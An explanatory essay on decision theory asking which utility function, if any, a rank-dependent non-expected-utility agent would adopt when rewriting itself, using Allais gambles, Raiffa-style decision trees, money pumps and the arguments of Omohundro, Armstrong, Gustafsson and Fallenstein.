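# Which utility function a non-expected-utility agent would adopt if it rewrote itself

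## Agents that do not maximise expected utility, and why they might rewrite themselves

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how a rational agent chooses under risk. The agent chooses between lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Its utility function gives every outcome a number, higher for better outcomes, and it ranks lotteries by their probability-weighted average utility. An agent that chooses this way is an expected-utility (EU) maximiser.

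Many agents do not maximise expected utility. For example, many people rank a well-known set of gambles, published by the economist Maurice Allais in 1953, in a way that is inconsistent with maximising the expected value of any utility function. Economists and philosophers have since developed decision rules that allow this ranking, and some of the philosophers think an agent can follow those rules and be perfectly rational.

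An agent that does not maximise expected utility can settle on a plan and later prefer to deviate from it, even if nothing happens that it had not allowed for. If it foresees this and can rewrite the way it will choose, it has a reason to do so. It might become an expected-utility maximiser, in which case it has to pick a utility function. It might instead become a copy of itself that keeps to its plans, or consider the alternatives and stay as it is. Which of these it does depends on exactly how it values lotteries and on what makes one successor better than another.

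### Expected utility and the independence axiom

For a lottery L with outcomes x₁ to xₙ and probabilities p₁ to pₙ, expected utility is

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

An agent can be an EU maximiser without having this formula in mind. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that if an agent's preferences satisfy four axioms, it ranks lotteries as if it were maximising the expectation of some utility function. That function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, which is also how Celsius and Fahrenheit differ. Lara Buchak's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022) sets out the axioms. Three of them are fairly mild: the agent can compare any two lotteries, its preferences are not circular, and if one lottery ranks between two others, the agent is indifferent between it and some mixture of those two.

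Under the remaining axiom, independence, mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, at the same probability, never reverses the preference between them. Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, puts a simple argument for it in terms of a coin. If the coin lands tails, you get the third lottery whatever you chose. If it lands heads, you are back to the original pair, so you should choose as you would have without the coin.

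The independence axiom makes utility average out in proportion to probability, and most rival theories give it up. *On The Independence Axiom*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, compares it to Euclid's parallel postulate, because dropping it leaves a different but still coherent theory. The agents discussed here violate independence but satisfy the other three axioms. Etchart-Vincent (2002) calls them non-EU in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*.

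### The Allais choices

Allais's example has two pairs of lotteries. In the first pair, the agent chooses between $1M for sure and a lottery with an 89% chance of $1M, a 10% chance of $5M and a 1% chance of nothing. Most people take the sure $1M. In the second pair, the agent chooses between an 11% chance of $1M and a 10% chance of $5M, with nothing otherwise. Many of the same people take the 10% chance of $5M.

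No utility function fits both choices. Preferring the sure million means that

u($1M) > 0.89u($1M) + 0.10u($5M) + 0.01u($0)

and taking 0.89u($1M) from both sides leaves 0.11u($1M) > 0.10u($5M) + 0.01u($0). Preferring the 10% chance of $5M means that 0.10u($5M) + 0.90u($0) > 0.11u($1M) + 0.89u($0). Take 0.89u($0) from both sides of that and the result is the same inequality pointing the other way.

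How often people show the Allais pattern depends a good deal on how experimenters ask. In *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko reviewed 83 experiments from 30 studies and called the effect fragile. It tends to appear when the payoffs are large and hypothetical, and when people see each lottery as a single list of probabilities rather than in stages. This matters for anyone using the pattern to describe people, but much less for asking whether an agent with these preferences would rewrite itself, and how, since the answer doesn't depend on how many such agents there are.

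### The rank-dependent formula

The best-known rule that yields the Allais choices starts from a different way of adding up expected utility. With the outcomes ordered from x₁ (the worst) to xₙ (the best), the agent is certain of at least u(x₁). For each better outcome xᵢ, it has some probability of getting at least xᵢ, which would add the step u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁). Expected utility equals u(x₁) plus the sum of these steps, each multiplied by its probability.

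*Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014), a blog post written for a session on Buchak's book, includes an example of an act that gives utility 3, 5 or 6 with probability 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 respectively. Starting from the worst outcome and adding each further gain, multiplied by the probability of getting at least that much, gives 3 + 0.7 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 4.8, which is also the act's expected utility.

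A rank-dependent agent does the same sum, except that it first passes each of those probabilities through a function r:

V = u(x₁) + Σ r(probability of at least xᵢ) × [u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)], summing from i = 2 to n

The function r rises throughout from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives expected utility. If r(p) = p², the act above scores 3 + 0.49 × 2 + 0.16 × 1 = 4.14, because the agent gives the upper steps less weight than their probabilities. Any convex r produces this pessimistic weighting. A concave r, such as r(p) = √p, produces optimistic weighting, and the act then scores about 5.31. Because r always rises, raising the chance of a better outcome always raises V. Easwaran (2026) explains in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* that this is why such an agent never prefers a lottery that is worse at every level.

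The economist John Quiggin published the rule in 1982 as "anticipated utility", a description of how people choose. Menahem Yaari's "dual theory" of 1987 is the special case in which u is just the amount of money, so r alone represents the agent's attitude to risk. Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* (2013) uses formally the same rule as Quiggin's but defends it as a theory of rational choice. Papers differ in which probabilities they apply the weighting function to. In *Prudence and higher-order risk attitudes in the rank-dependent utility model* (2024) it acts on the chance of beating each level, much as above, whereas in *Probability Premium and Attitude Towards Probability* (2021) it acts on the chance of doing no better. A pessimist's function is convex under the first convention and concave under the second.

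Buchak's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry uses two coffee drinkers to explain why a rational agent might weight outcomes this way. Both prefer one cup for certain to a coin flip between two cups and none. The first does not want a second cup. The second would enjoy it as much as the first cup, but wants a guaranteed minimum and would give that up only for a very large upside. Expected utility theory has to describe both as people for whom extra coffee is worth less and less. Rank-dependent theory distinguishes them correctly, with a curved u for the first drinker and a curved r for the second.

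### The example, with numbers

Buchak's running example is enough to illustrate the whole problem. With u($0) = 0, u($1M) = 1, u($5M) = 2, and r(p) = p², Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, give the four scores shown below beside the expected utilities.

| Lottery | Expected utility | V |
|---|---|---|
| $1M for sure | 1 | 1 |
| 89% $1M, 10% $5M, 1% nothing | 1.09 | 0.9901 |
| 11% $1M, 89% nothing | 0.11 | 0.0121 |
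| 10% $5M, 90% nothing | 0.20 | 0.02 |

An EU maximiser with this u chooses the chance of $5M in both pairs. The rank-dependent agent chooses the certain $1M in one pair and the chance of $5M in the other, which is the Allais pattern.

When r(p) = p², V is the expected utility of the worse of two independent draws from the lottery. The worse draw is at least x only if both draws are, and if each draw is at least x with probability p, that happens with probability p². In the lottery with the 1% chance of nothing, both draws pay something with probability 0.99² = 0.9801, and both pay $5M with probability 0.1² = 0.01. The worse draw is therefore $5M with probability 0.01, $1M with probability 0.9701 and nothing with probability 0.0199, so V = 0.9701 × 1 + 0.01 × 2 = 0.9901. The agent treats a 1% chance of nothing as if it were nearly 2%, and a 10% chance of $5M as if it were 1%.

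This r makes an agent very cautious. Thoma and Weisberg point out that someone with this r, and utility linear in money, would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $299. Their deeper objection is that Buchak's rule applies to final outcomes, which include everything the agent cares about, and winning $1M does not settle how the rest of a person's life goes. Suppose each prize only shifts a bell curve of possible lives, with a standard deviation of 0.2 on the utility scale. Then the "sure" million scores about 0.887 and the rival gamble about 0.900, so the Allais pattern disappears. This is a good objection to using the rule to explain how ordinary people choose between such prizes. An example about self-rewriting can avoid it by stipulating that the three amounts are final outcomes and that nothing else is at stake.

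### Two trees

So far the agent has chosen once and then waited. Problems arise when some of the uncertainty resolves before it chooses. Howard Raiffa illustrated this in 1968 with an example that Lotito retells. At 8.55 the agent plans what it will choose. At 9.00 it draws a ball from an urn holding 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. If the ball is orange, the agent gets a fixed prize. If it is white, the agent chooses at 9.05 between $1M for sure and a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5M and a 1/11 chance of nothing.

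Let the prize for an orange ball be $1M, and call this the $1M tree. If the agent plans to take the sure money, it gets $1M whatever happens. If it plans to gamble, its chance of $5M is 0.11 × 10/11 = 0.10, its chance of nothing is 0.01, and otherwise it has $1M. These are the lotteries of the first Allais pair, so the plans score 1 and 0.9901, and the best advance plan is to take the sure money. (The agent is treating a lottery in two stages as equivalent to the single lottery that results from multiplying the probabilities through. Most writers on the subject assume this.)

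It is now 9.05 and the ball was white. If the agent re-evaluates its two options, the sure million scores 1 and the gamble scores (10/11)² × 2, which is 1.653, so it prefers the gamble.

The agent has learned only that one of the two things it had allowed for took place, but its weights have changed. Gambling means risking the first step up, from nothing to $1M, for a chance at the second, from $1M to $5M. In plain probabilities, the chance of gaining the second step is ten times the chance of losing the first, both before the draw (0.10 against 0.01) and after it (10/11 against 1/11), so an EU maximiser never changes its mind. In the rank-dependent agent's weights, the comparison is 0.01 against 0.0199 at 8.55, about one to two, and 0.826 against 0.174 at 9.05, nearly five to one. The weights change because the $5M occupies only the top tenth of the lottery before the draw, where a pessimist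 gives it little weight, but most of the lottery afterwards.

*Consistent Investment of Sophisticated Rank-Dependent Utility Agents in Continuous Time* (Hu, Jin and Zhou, 2020) describes the same effect over a longer period. An investor watches a price that moves up or down ten times, with equal chances each time. At the start, the probability of ten rises in a row is one in 1,024, and an investor who exaggerates small probabilities greatly exaggerates this one. Just before the last move, the probability is a half if the first nine moves were rises and zero otherwise, so the investor hardly exaggerates it.

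In the $0 tree, an orange ball pays nothing. The plans are now the other Allais pair. The agent values the plan to take the sure money at 0.0121 and the plan to gamble at 0.02, so it plans to gamble. At 9.05 it faces the same choice as in the $1M tree and again values the gamble at 1.653 against 1 for the sure money, so it follows its plan.

That agreement depends partly on the choice of r. Because r is a power of p, mixing any lottery with a chance of the worst outcome multiplies its score by a constant, here r(0.11) = 0.0121, so the order cannot change. Weighting functions that are not powers of p do not have this property. The experiments in *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?* (Hey and Lotito, 2007) focus on people who prefer £30 for sure to an 80% chance of £50, but prefer a 20% chance of £50 to a 25% chance of £30. The second pair is the first pair mixed with a 75% chance of nothing,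 so an agent with r(p) = p² would never reverse its preference in this way.

No choice of r lets an agent keep the Allais pattern and stick to its plan in both trees. The argument, which Lotito takes from the economist Mark Machina, is that the choice at 9.05 is the same in each tree, while the best advance plans are opposite. An agent that would gamble at 9.05 breaks its plan in the $1M tree, and one that would take the money breaks its plan in the $0 tree. In 1988 Peter Hammond turned this point into a theorem, which Etchart-Vincent restates. It covers agents that satisfy the three tame axioms, multiply probabilities through, and consider only what can still happen when they choose. Such an agent can be sure of keeping to its plans in every tree only if it also satisfies independence.

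### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

An agent's choices in the $1M tree depend on what it knows about itself and how it uses that knowledge. The three main types in the literature are naive, sophisticated and resolute agents. The economist Robert Strotz described naive and sophisticated planners in 1955, in work on people who cannot stick to a spending plan. Hammond generalised the account in 1976, and Edward McClennen developed resolute choice in a 1990 book.

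A naive agent plans as if it will follow its plan, but then makes each later choice afresh. At 8.55 it intends to take the sure million, but at 9.05, holding a white ball, it gambles. Overall, it gets the lottery that scores 0.9901, though it expected the one that scores 1.

A sophisticated agent correctly predicts its own later choices and picks the best plan that it will actually follow. At 8.55 it works out that it will gamble after a white ball, so it can't count on following the plan to take the sure money. It therefore plans to gamble. It too ends up with 0.9901, but it foresaw this.

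A resolute agent carries out the plan it judged best in advance, even if evaluating its options afresh at the later choice would favour something else. It takes the million at 9.05 and scores 1.

The naive and the sophisticated agent do equally badly in this tree only because they have nothing to decide before the draw. They choose differently in Hammond's own example, where someone is wondering whether to try an addictive drug. This person would most like to take it for a while and then stop, but once addicted will not want to stop. The naive agent starts, meaning to stop, and becomes an addict. The sophisticated agent foresees this and never starts. The resolute agent starts and then stops.

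Hey and Lotito had 50 students make choices in twelve decision trees and bid money for the right to play each one, then estimated each student's type from both sets of data. Most were naive or resolute, with slightly more naive, and very few were sophisticated. The exact split is unreliable because the sample is small and the data are noisy (in earlier experiments, people asked the same question twice gave different answers about 25 to 35% of the time). But if sophistication is anywhere near that rare, few people would want a rewrite. An agent that rewrites itself must know how it will choose if it does nothing, whereas a naive agent expects to follow its plan and so has no reason to alter itself.

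Such an agent can sometimes use an external device to bind itself. Ulysses, for example, had himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens and still sail away. Etchart-Vincent notes that, strictly speaking, such a device changes the problem, because it adds an option at the start that the original decision tree did not have. An agent that rewrites itself at 8.55 is making the same kind of move, with more options, since it chooses which agent will make the choice at 9.05.

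### How the agent scores its possible successors

The successor is the agent that makes the later choices, and it may be the original agent left unchanged. In a given decision tree, each possible successor's choices and the chance events together determine one overall lottery. The agent ranks the possible successors by the V of these lotteries, using the V it has at the time of rewriting.

In the $1M tree, an unchanged self gambles and scores 0.9901, while a resolute copy takes the money and scores 1. Becoming an EU maximiser with the agent's existing utility function gains nothing in this tree, because that maximiser compares 10/11 × 2 = 1.818 with 1, gambles, and also scores 0.9901. An EU maximiser for which $5M was only slightly better than $1M would take the sure money and score 1, so the gain depends on which utility function the agent adopts. One candidate is what Machina (1982) called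 the local utility function, the one whose expectation best approximates V near a given lottery. In the $0 tree, taken alone, the unchanged self already carries out the best plan and scores 0.02. In this example, the case for a rewrite therefore rests on avoiding a loss of 0.0099 in the $1M tree and whatever further losses staying unchanged would bring.

The rule must be applied to whole lotteries. An EU maximiser can value the later choice first, write that value at the end of its branch, and then value the tree, but this shortcut gives the wrong score for the rank-dependent agent. The agent would put 1.653 at the end of the white-ball branch of the $1M tree, and the tree would score 1 + 0.0121 × 0.653, or about 1.008. That is more than the sure million, although the lottery the agent would actually get scores 0.9901. Thoma and Weisberg give an example without choices, in which equal chances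 of utility 0, 1 and 2 score 5/9. Replacing the two lower outcomes with a single one at their joint value, 1/4, lowers the score to 4/9.

The rule's other feature is that only the agent's present V counts. The rule gives no weight to how much a successor with different preferences would like the lottery it brings about, or to the agent's own valuation at 9.05, when it would want the gamble. The agent rewrites itself at 8.55, and the preferences it has then are the only ones it can act on. The 9.05 valuation belongs to the same agent, so it may have just as good a claim to count when the question is what would be best for the agent over its whole life.

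## The case that it would become an expected-utility maximiser

Most people who expect a non-EU agent to turn itself into an EU maximiser write about artificial intelligence, since a program might be able to edit its own code. An early example is *The basic AI drives* (2008), by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, which argues that self-improving systems will tend to restate their goals as utility functions and to act roughly like the rational agents of economics. He explains why in the transcript of his talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). A system that improves its own software benefits for the rest of its existence, so it has a strong motive to look for improvements. An agent that does not behave as if it were maximising expected utility is open to exploitation, meaning that it can lose resources with no compensating benefit by its own values. Competitors and natural selection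 only act against weaknesses that are currently being exploited, but a system that examines its own design can consider every weakness it might have, and it will remove them all if that doesn't take too many resources.

Omohundro's example is an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and so wastes its time travelling in circles. A rank-dependent agent's preferences are never circular, so the argument applies to it only if violating independence also leaves it worse off, and showing that requires a different example.

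### The argument in four steps

Stuart Armstrong puts the claim more carefully in *Closest stable alternative preferences*. He begins with what he calls almost a theorem, that an EU maximiser is stable, meaning it stays an EU maximiser when given the chance to modify itself. This has exceptions, for instance when other agents care about how it works inside as well as what it does. He thinks the converse is somewhat stronger. An agent that does not maximise expected utility is under pressure to become isomorphic to one that does, meaning that it makes the same choices, whether or not it ever calculates a utility. The resulting utility function might not be the one it started with.

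For the rank-dependent agent in the $1M tree, the argument goes like this:

1. If it stays as it is, it departs from its best advance plan. It wants at 8.55 to take the sure million, and at 9.05, after a white ball, it gambles.
2. This costs it something by its own V, because it ends up with a lottery that scores 0.9901 when 1 was available.
3. An EU successor never departs from its plans.
4. If the successor has a suitable utility function, the plan it keeps to is the one the agent wanted.

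The loss in step 2 is 0.0099. Subtracting the same amount of utility from every outcome lowers V by that amount, so the agent would give up any amount of utility less than 0.0099 to be sure of taking the million. If utility is linear in money between $0 and $1M, 0.0099 of utility equals $9,900.

Step 3 holds for any utility function. Call the successor's function u*. At 8.55 it values a plan at

0.89 × u*(prize for orange) + 0.11 × (expected u* of its choice at 9.05)

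The first term is the same whatever the successor plans to do after a white ball, so the plan with the highest total includes the best choice at 9.05. The successor then has no reason to change its plan at 9.05, and the same is true of every later draw in a longer tree. V doesn't split into separate terms in this way.

Step 4 depends on the choice of u*. Let u*($0) = 0 and u*($1M) = 1. The successor takes the sure money if 1 is more than 10/11 × u*($5M), that is, if u*($5M) is below 1.1. The agent's own u puts $5M at 2, which is too high, but 1.05 would work. So Armstrong's "perhaps not of u" is right in this tree. Finding a suitable function for one small tree does not prove that every tree has one.

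Armstrong's *Agents that don't become maximisers* describes a class of agents for which the prediction seems to fail. These agents maximise some function f of the expected value of a utility U, where f rises in some places and falls in others. For example, an agent that wants the expected value of U to be as near to ½ as possible would choose a coin flip between U = 0 and U = 1 over either of them for certain. An expected-utility maximiser never ranks a coin flip above both of its possible results, so no utility function could give a successor this preference.

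### Money pumps

The usual way to show that violating independence is costly is a money pump, a series of offers that leaves an agent paying for something it could have kept for free. In 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, described a simple one for the Allais pattern in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. His gambles differ slightly from Allais's. The first choice is between $1M for sure (A) and a 90% chance of $5M (B). The second halves both chances, making A a 50% chance of $1M and B a 45% chance of $5M. The agent prefers A in the first choice and B in the second.

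A switch is set to A, which gives the agent $1M for sure, and can be moved to B, which gives it a 90% chance of $5M. In a minute, a coin flip will decide whether the agent gets whatever the switch is set to or nothing. Before the flip, A amounts to a 50% chance of $1M and B to a 45% chance of $5M. The agent prefers B, so it pays a penny to move the switch. If it wins the flip, it is choosing between a sure $1M and a 90% chance of $5M. It now prefers A, so it pays another penny to move the switch back. If it loses the flip, it gets nothing and has wasted the first penny. In both cases, it would have been better off leaving the switch alone.

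The rank-dependent agent with r(p) = p² does not fall for this trick. It values a 90% chance of $5M at 0.81 × 2 = 1.62, so it prefers B before and after the flip. It does fall for the same trick in the $1M tree. If the switch is set to the gamble at 8.55, the agent pays a penny to move it to the sure money, because it values the sure money at 1 and the gamble at 0.9901. At 9.05, holding a white ball, it pays another penny to move the switch back, because it now values the gamble at 1.653 and the sure money still at 1.

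Only a naive agent pays twice. A sophisticated agent knows that it would move the switch back, so it doesn't pay for the first move. Yudkowsky concludes that any agent that can't be viewed as an EU maximiser uses a strategy that some other strategy beats, which is more than this example can support. He says in a footnote that his examples are intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, and he thinks the real argument is Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, a result in statistics that he doesn't try to explain.

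Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) gives a money pump for independence that works on agents that look ahead. It requires that the victim know the whole set-up in advance, since losing to somebody who knows more than you do need not be a sign of irrationality. The pump fits the $1M tree exactly. The agent is initially due to receive $1M whichever ball it draws. Before the draw, it can accept an offer of $1M minus a fee, after which it gets no further offers. If it refuses and the ball is white, it will be offered a swap of the $1M for the gamble.

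A sophisticated agent knows that it would accept the second offer, so refusing the first would leave it with the lottery that scores 0.9901. It therefore pays any fee below $9,900, even though it could have had the whole million by refusing both offers. *On The Independence Axiom* counts sophisticated agents as immune to money pumps because they never make a plan that they will later abandon. That is true, but they still pay for something they could have kept for free, and such an agent would be willing to pay exactly that fee for a rewrite.

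Someone might object that the whole million was never really available, since the agent at 8.55 couldn't control what it would do at 9.05. Gustafsson answers a similar objection about circular preferences. He agrees that paying is reasonable given the preferences, but he criticises the preferences themselves because they prevent the agent from securing the better result. Unlike most agents, one that can rewrite itself can act on this criticism by changing its preferences.

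### Sequential dominance

A second argument by Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, reaches the same conclusion without anyone paying for anything. It uses a tree with the same shape as the $1M tree and two premises. The first is that a rational agent does not follow a plan while it prefers the prospect of another plan it could follow. At 8.55 this forbids the rank-dependent agent from following the plan to gamble. At 9.05, after a white ball, it forbids the agent from taking the money. The agent must do one or the other, so it must violate the premise. The second premise is that rational preferences never force an agent to violate a requirement of rationality in any possible situation. The agent's preferences are therefore irrational.

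This does not yet cover everyone who makes the Allais choices, because those choices leave open what a person would prefer at 9.05. Gustafsson covers the rest with another tree, in which a fair coin decides which of the two Allais pairs the agent will choose from. In each pair, the agent prefers one lottery by enough that it would still choose it if every prize in it were a dollar smaller. With the prizes reduced in this way, the agent has a 50% chance of $1M, a 5% chance of $5M and a 45% chance of nothing before the coin lands, less a dollar in every case. If it had planned to choose the other lottery in each pair, it would have had the same chances and kept the dollar.

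The extra premises are that a strict preference survives a small enough loss, and that an agent prefers a lottery that improves every outcome and leaves the probabilities unchanged. A rank-dependent agent can't object to either. Gustafsson points out that Buchak, who defends the Allais choices, accepts a stronger version of the second. The agent can reject the premise about plans, at least for the later choice, where that premise compares only what can still happen. Resolute agents reject it there.

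### Possible losses and expected losses

Both arguments show that the agent does badly in some trees. One possible situation is enough for Gustafsson's second premise, because he is asking whether the preferences are rational. To predict that the agent would rewrite itself, we also need to know that it expects to face trees like these, and that it expects to lose more in them than it would by rewriting itself.

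Brief statements of the argument can make this gap easy to miss. Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, credits the argument to Omohundro and Yudkowsky and describes it roughly as the claim that, if an agent doesn't maximise expected utility, someone could offer it trades that guarantee a loss. That doesn't mean anyone will. *There are no coherence theorems*, a post that disputes the argument, states the missing step as a premise, that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue strategies that some other available strategy beats.

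How much a possible tree matters to the rank-dependent agent also depends on what it will get if the tree doesn't come up. Suppose it has a 10% chance of facing the $1M tree and otherwise receives $1M. If it stays unchanged, it has a 0.1% chance of nothing and a 1% chance of $5M. Its V is 0.999² + 0.01² = 0.9981, so it loses 0.0019 compared with the sure million. If it instead receives nothing when the tree doesn't come up, all its scores are multiplied by 0.1², and it loses only about 0.0001. Weighting the original loss by the tree's 10% chance would give about 0.001. The pessimistic agent loses nearly twice that amount in the first case and about a tenth of it in the second.

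Armstrong says that an agent making a single decision is under no pressure to become an EU maximiser, while one making trillions of related decisions is under a lot. The first claim is clearly right, because with only one choice and no chance event before it, planning and choosing are the same act. The second is plausible, but he gives no calculation, and the losses from separate decision trees can't just be added up, since V evaluates everything the agent will face as one lottery.

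In *AI prediction case study 5*, Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh make a related point about Omohundro's prediction. People are not EU maximisers, and they do fall for things like extended warranties, but they don't usually lose money repeatedly to the same trick. An AI that protected itself about as well would be under only weak pressure to change. The pressure would be strongest in a competitive environment, where others are looking for weaknesses to exploit.

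This is a good reply to an argument that relies on exploiters. It is less effective against the $1M tree, in which nobody is trying to take the agent's money. That tree requires only a choice made after some of the uncertainty has resolved, and most choices are like that. It is still an open question how often such a choice would make the agent depart from its plan, and how much it would lose by doing so.

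### One choice among complete plans

Benja Fallenstein's *Why you must maximize expected utility* defends the independence axiom without relying on the agent losing money. Fallenstein at first found money pumps unconvincing, because it seemed that an agent could break the axiom only in situations where nobody could exploit the violation.

Fallenstein asks you to imagine handing your decisions to a genie, a very powerful AI. The genie makes only one choice, between lookup tables that each list what to do in every situation that might come up, and you have to give it a formula for ranking them. The ranking may depend only on how probable each table makes each outcome, so anything you care about has to be part of the description of the outcomes. For instance, a parent who would rather toss a coin than simply decide which child gets the old car has to count "I tossed a coin and the younger child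 got it" as a different outcome from "I decided that the younger child would get it".

So far nothing requires expected utility. V is itself a formula that ranks tables by the probabilities they give to outcomes. A genie using V in the $1M tree would choose the table in which the agent takes the money after a white ball, and the agent would score 1.

Independence comes from a further premise, which Fallenstein supports by comparing actions with hypotheses. If one result of an experiment would make a hypothesis more likely and the other would leave its probability unchanged, you should already think it more likely than you do. Fallenstein thinks the same is true of actions: if one result would make an action look more attractive than it does now, and the other would make it look no less attractive, you should already find it more attractive. In one example, you can bet on heads to win $10,000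 or on tails to win $100, and you get $1 if you are wrong. There is a 3% chance that the organiser will call the game off. If the game goes ahead, you would rather have bet on heads, and if it doesn't, your bet makes no difference, so you should bet on heads.

The rank-dependent agent violates this premise in the $1M tree. If it learns that the ball is white, it prefers gambling to taking the money, and if it learns that the ball is orange, there is no difference between the two plans. But at 8.55 it prefers the plan of taking the money. Fallenstein says that the premise is equivalent to the independence axiom, so someone who thinks the agent's preferences are reasonable will need a further reason to accept it. The comparison with evidence is not such a reason. The rule about hypotheses holds because your present probability must be the average of the probabilities you might have after the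 experiment, weighted by how likely each result is. EU maximisers and rank-dependent agents disagree about whether the value of a plan must be an average in the same way.

Fallenstein also assumes that an agent can never rule out facing a choice of this kind, for any lotteries and any probability. This assumption extends the argument from particular examples to a utility function that covers all lotteries. Without it, an agent that expects to face only certain decision trees could satisfy the premise in those trees and ignore it elsewhere.

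Fallenstein ends by describing two ways of applying the theory over time, and leaves readers to work out whether it matters which they use. You can decide afresh at each moment, taking into account what you will do later, or choose a complete plan once and stick with it. For an EU maximiser the two agree in all the trees described here, by step 3 above. For the rank-dependent agent in the $1M tree, the first is sophisticated choice and the second is resolute choice, and the difference between them is the 0.0099.

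### Agents with limited memory

An agent able to choose among complete plans and then keep to its choice could avoid the loss without becoming an EU maximiser. Armstrong accepts this. He calls it making an "ultra choice" and notes that it leaves only one decision, to which independence need not apply. He also describes an "unlosing agent", which keeps its existing preferences and a record of its past decisions. When it is about to break independence in a way that would hurt it, it chooses something else.

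The best practical reason for choosing an EU successor is that real agents can't survey their whole future or consult their entire history every time they make a decision. An agent that means to carry out its best advance plan in both the $1M tree and the $0 tree has to remember at 9.05 what an orange ball would have paid. In a tree with ten coin flips, it ends up on one of 1,024 branches, and the right choice might depend on the prizes on the other 1,023.

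An EU successor can forget all of those branches, because it only needs to know u* and what can still happen. The agent could write its plan as a list of instructions, but if each branch ends in a choice, the list needs 1,024 entries. A utility function needs one number for each possible outcome, which is three numbers in the example. This saving is useful only if the function leads to the right choices. In the $0 tree, taken alone, the best plan is to gamble, and u*($5M) would have to be above 1.1 instead of below it. The agent must therefore take account of which trees it expects before it discards the rest of the information.

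Armstrong isn't sure how a bounded agent would go about this. It might make an approximate ultra choice, or it might make decisions as they come and replace its record of them with a compatible utility function once the record becomes too long to consult easily. He expects that limits on storage, computing power and time horizon would each lead to different stable preferences. He offers this as a subject for research and says the post contains no new results.

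## The case that it would become a resolute copy of itself

The rank-dependent agent in the $1M tree likes its plan but dislikes what it will do at 9.05, and it could change only that later behavior. A resolute copy would keep V, use it to find the best advance plan, and then carry out the plan without choosing again. The agent wouldn't have to look for a new utility function, and a short argument shows that no other successor could score higher.

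### Why no successor scores higher

Any successor's choices amount to a plan, and the agent scores the successor by the V of that plan's lottery. The resolute copy carries out the plan with the highest score. It therefore scores at least as high as an EU maximiser with any utility function, and at least as high as any design that nobody has thought of yet. (If successors can toss coins to make up their minds, plans that include coin tosses count as plans too.)

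In the $1M tree, the resolute copy and an EU maximiser with u*($5M) = 1.05 both score 1. The argument shows that an EU successor can't do better than the resolute copy, but it doesn't show whether one can always do as well. In the $0 tree, the same resolute copy gambles and scores 0.02.

Gustafsson's money pump also fails against the copy, which refuses both offers and keeps the whole million.

His coin tree gives a less obvious result. A fair coin decides which of the two Allais pairs the agent will choose from, and an agent that makes the usual Allais choices loses a dollar it could have kept. The agent has four possible plans before the coin lands. Their scores with r(p) = p² are as follows, leaving out the dollar because it is too small to affect the order.

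| Choice from the first pair | Choice from the second pair | V before the toss |
|---|---|---|
| $1M for sure | 11% chance of $1M | 0.3080 |
| 89% $1M, 10% $5M, 1% nothing | 10% chance of $5M | 0.3070 |
| $1M for sure | 10% chance of $5M | 0.3050 |
| 89% $1M, 10% $5M, 1% nothing | 11% chance of $1M | 0.3050 |

The Allais choices, in the third row, tie for last. The resolute copy follows the plan in the first row, so it doesn't show the Allais pattern in this tree. It still has the V that produces the pattern when it faces each pair on its own.

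V depends only on the lottery, so the argument assumes that every candidate takes the same resources to build, store and run. It also assumes that nobody else treats the successor differently because of how it works inside, and that the agent can foresee the decision tree. What the copy does in unplanned choices is a further problem.

### Giving up consequentialism

The standard objection to a resolute agent is that a rational agent should not base its choices on earlier plans or on outcomes it can no longer reach. Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, derived the independence axiom from conditions on how an agent behaves in decision trees. The core of the derivation starts with an agent that prefers A to B and faces a tree in which it will choose between A and B with probability p, and will otherwise receive C.

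1. When the agent reaches the choice, C is no longer possible. If the agent considers only what can still happen, it chooses A. Decision theorists call this condition consequentialism, and it is not the same thing as the moral theory.
2. If the agent keeps to its plans, which they call dynamic consistency, then it must have planned to choose A.
3. If the agent multiplies the probabilities through, its plans were a lottery giving A with probability p and otherwise C, and the same lottery with B in place of A. It therefore prefers the lottery with A.

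Since this works for any C and any p, the agent satisfies independence.

Etchart-Vincent also infers from the theorem that an agent violating independence must give up at least one of the three conditions, and can choose which. Naive and sophisticated agents give up dynamic consistency, while a resolute agent gives up consequentialism. An agent could instead treat a two-stage lottery as different from the equivalent single lottery, as people often do, but this makes decision trees awkward to calculate with, and few theorists have pursued it.

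Hammond regards consequentialism as a principle of rationality, so for him the theorem settles the matter in favour of expected utility. The agent at 8.55 considers only what score each successor will get. Consequentialism lowers its score by 0.0099 in the $1M tree if it leaves the rest of itself alone, so it has a reason to build a successor that isn't consequentialist.

### Why the later self would go along with it

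A person can't simply decide to be resolute, so much of the literature is about what would make someone carry out a plan that no longer appeals. McClennen argued in 1990 that a person's earlier and later selves can cooperate because both can expect to gain from it. Etchart-Vincent finds this plausible, since the selves share many interests and can't hide their intentions from each other.

Whether both selves gain from resoluteness depends on the tree. In Gustafsson's money pump, both do. If the agent at 8.55 can't trust its later self, it pays the fee, and the agent at 9.05 has $1M minus the fee. If it can, the agent at 9.05 has the whole million. In the plain $1M tree, the agent at 8.55 has nothing to decide, so the later self loses nothing by being distrusted. McClennen's argument therefore gives an agent holding a white ball no reason to be resolute, since it would give up an option it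 values at 1.653 for one it values at 1 and get nothing in return.

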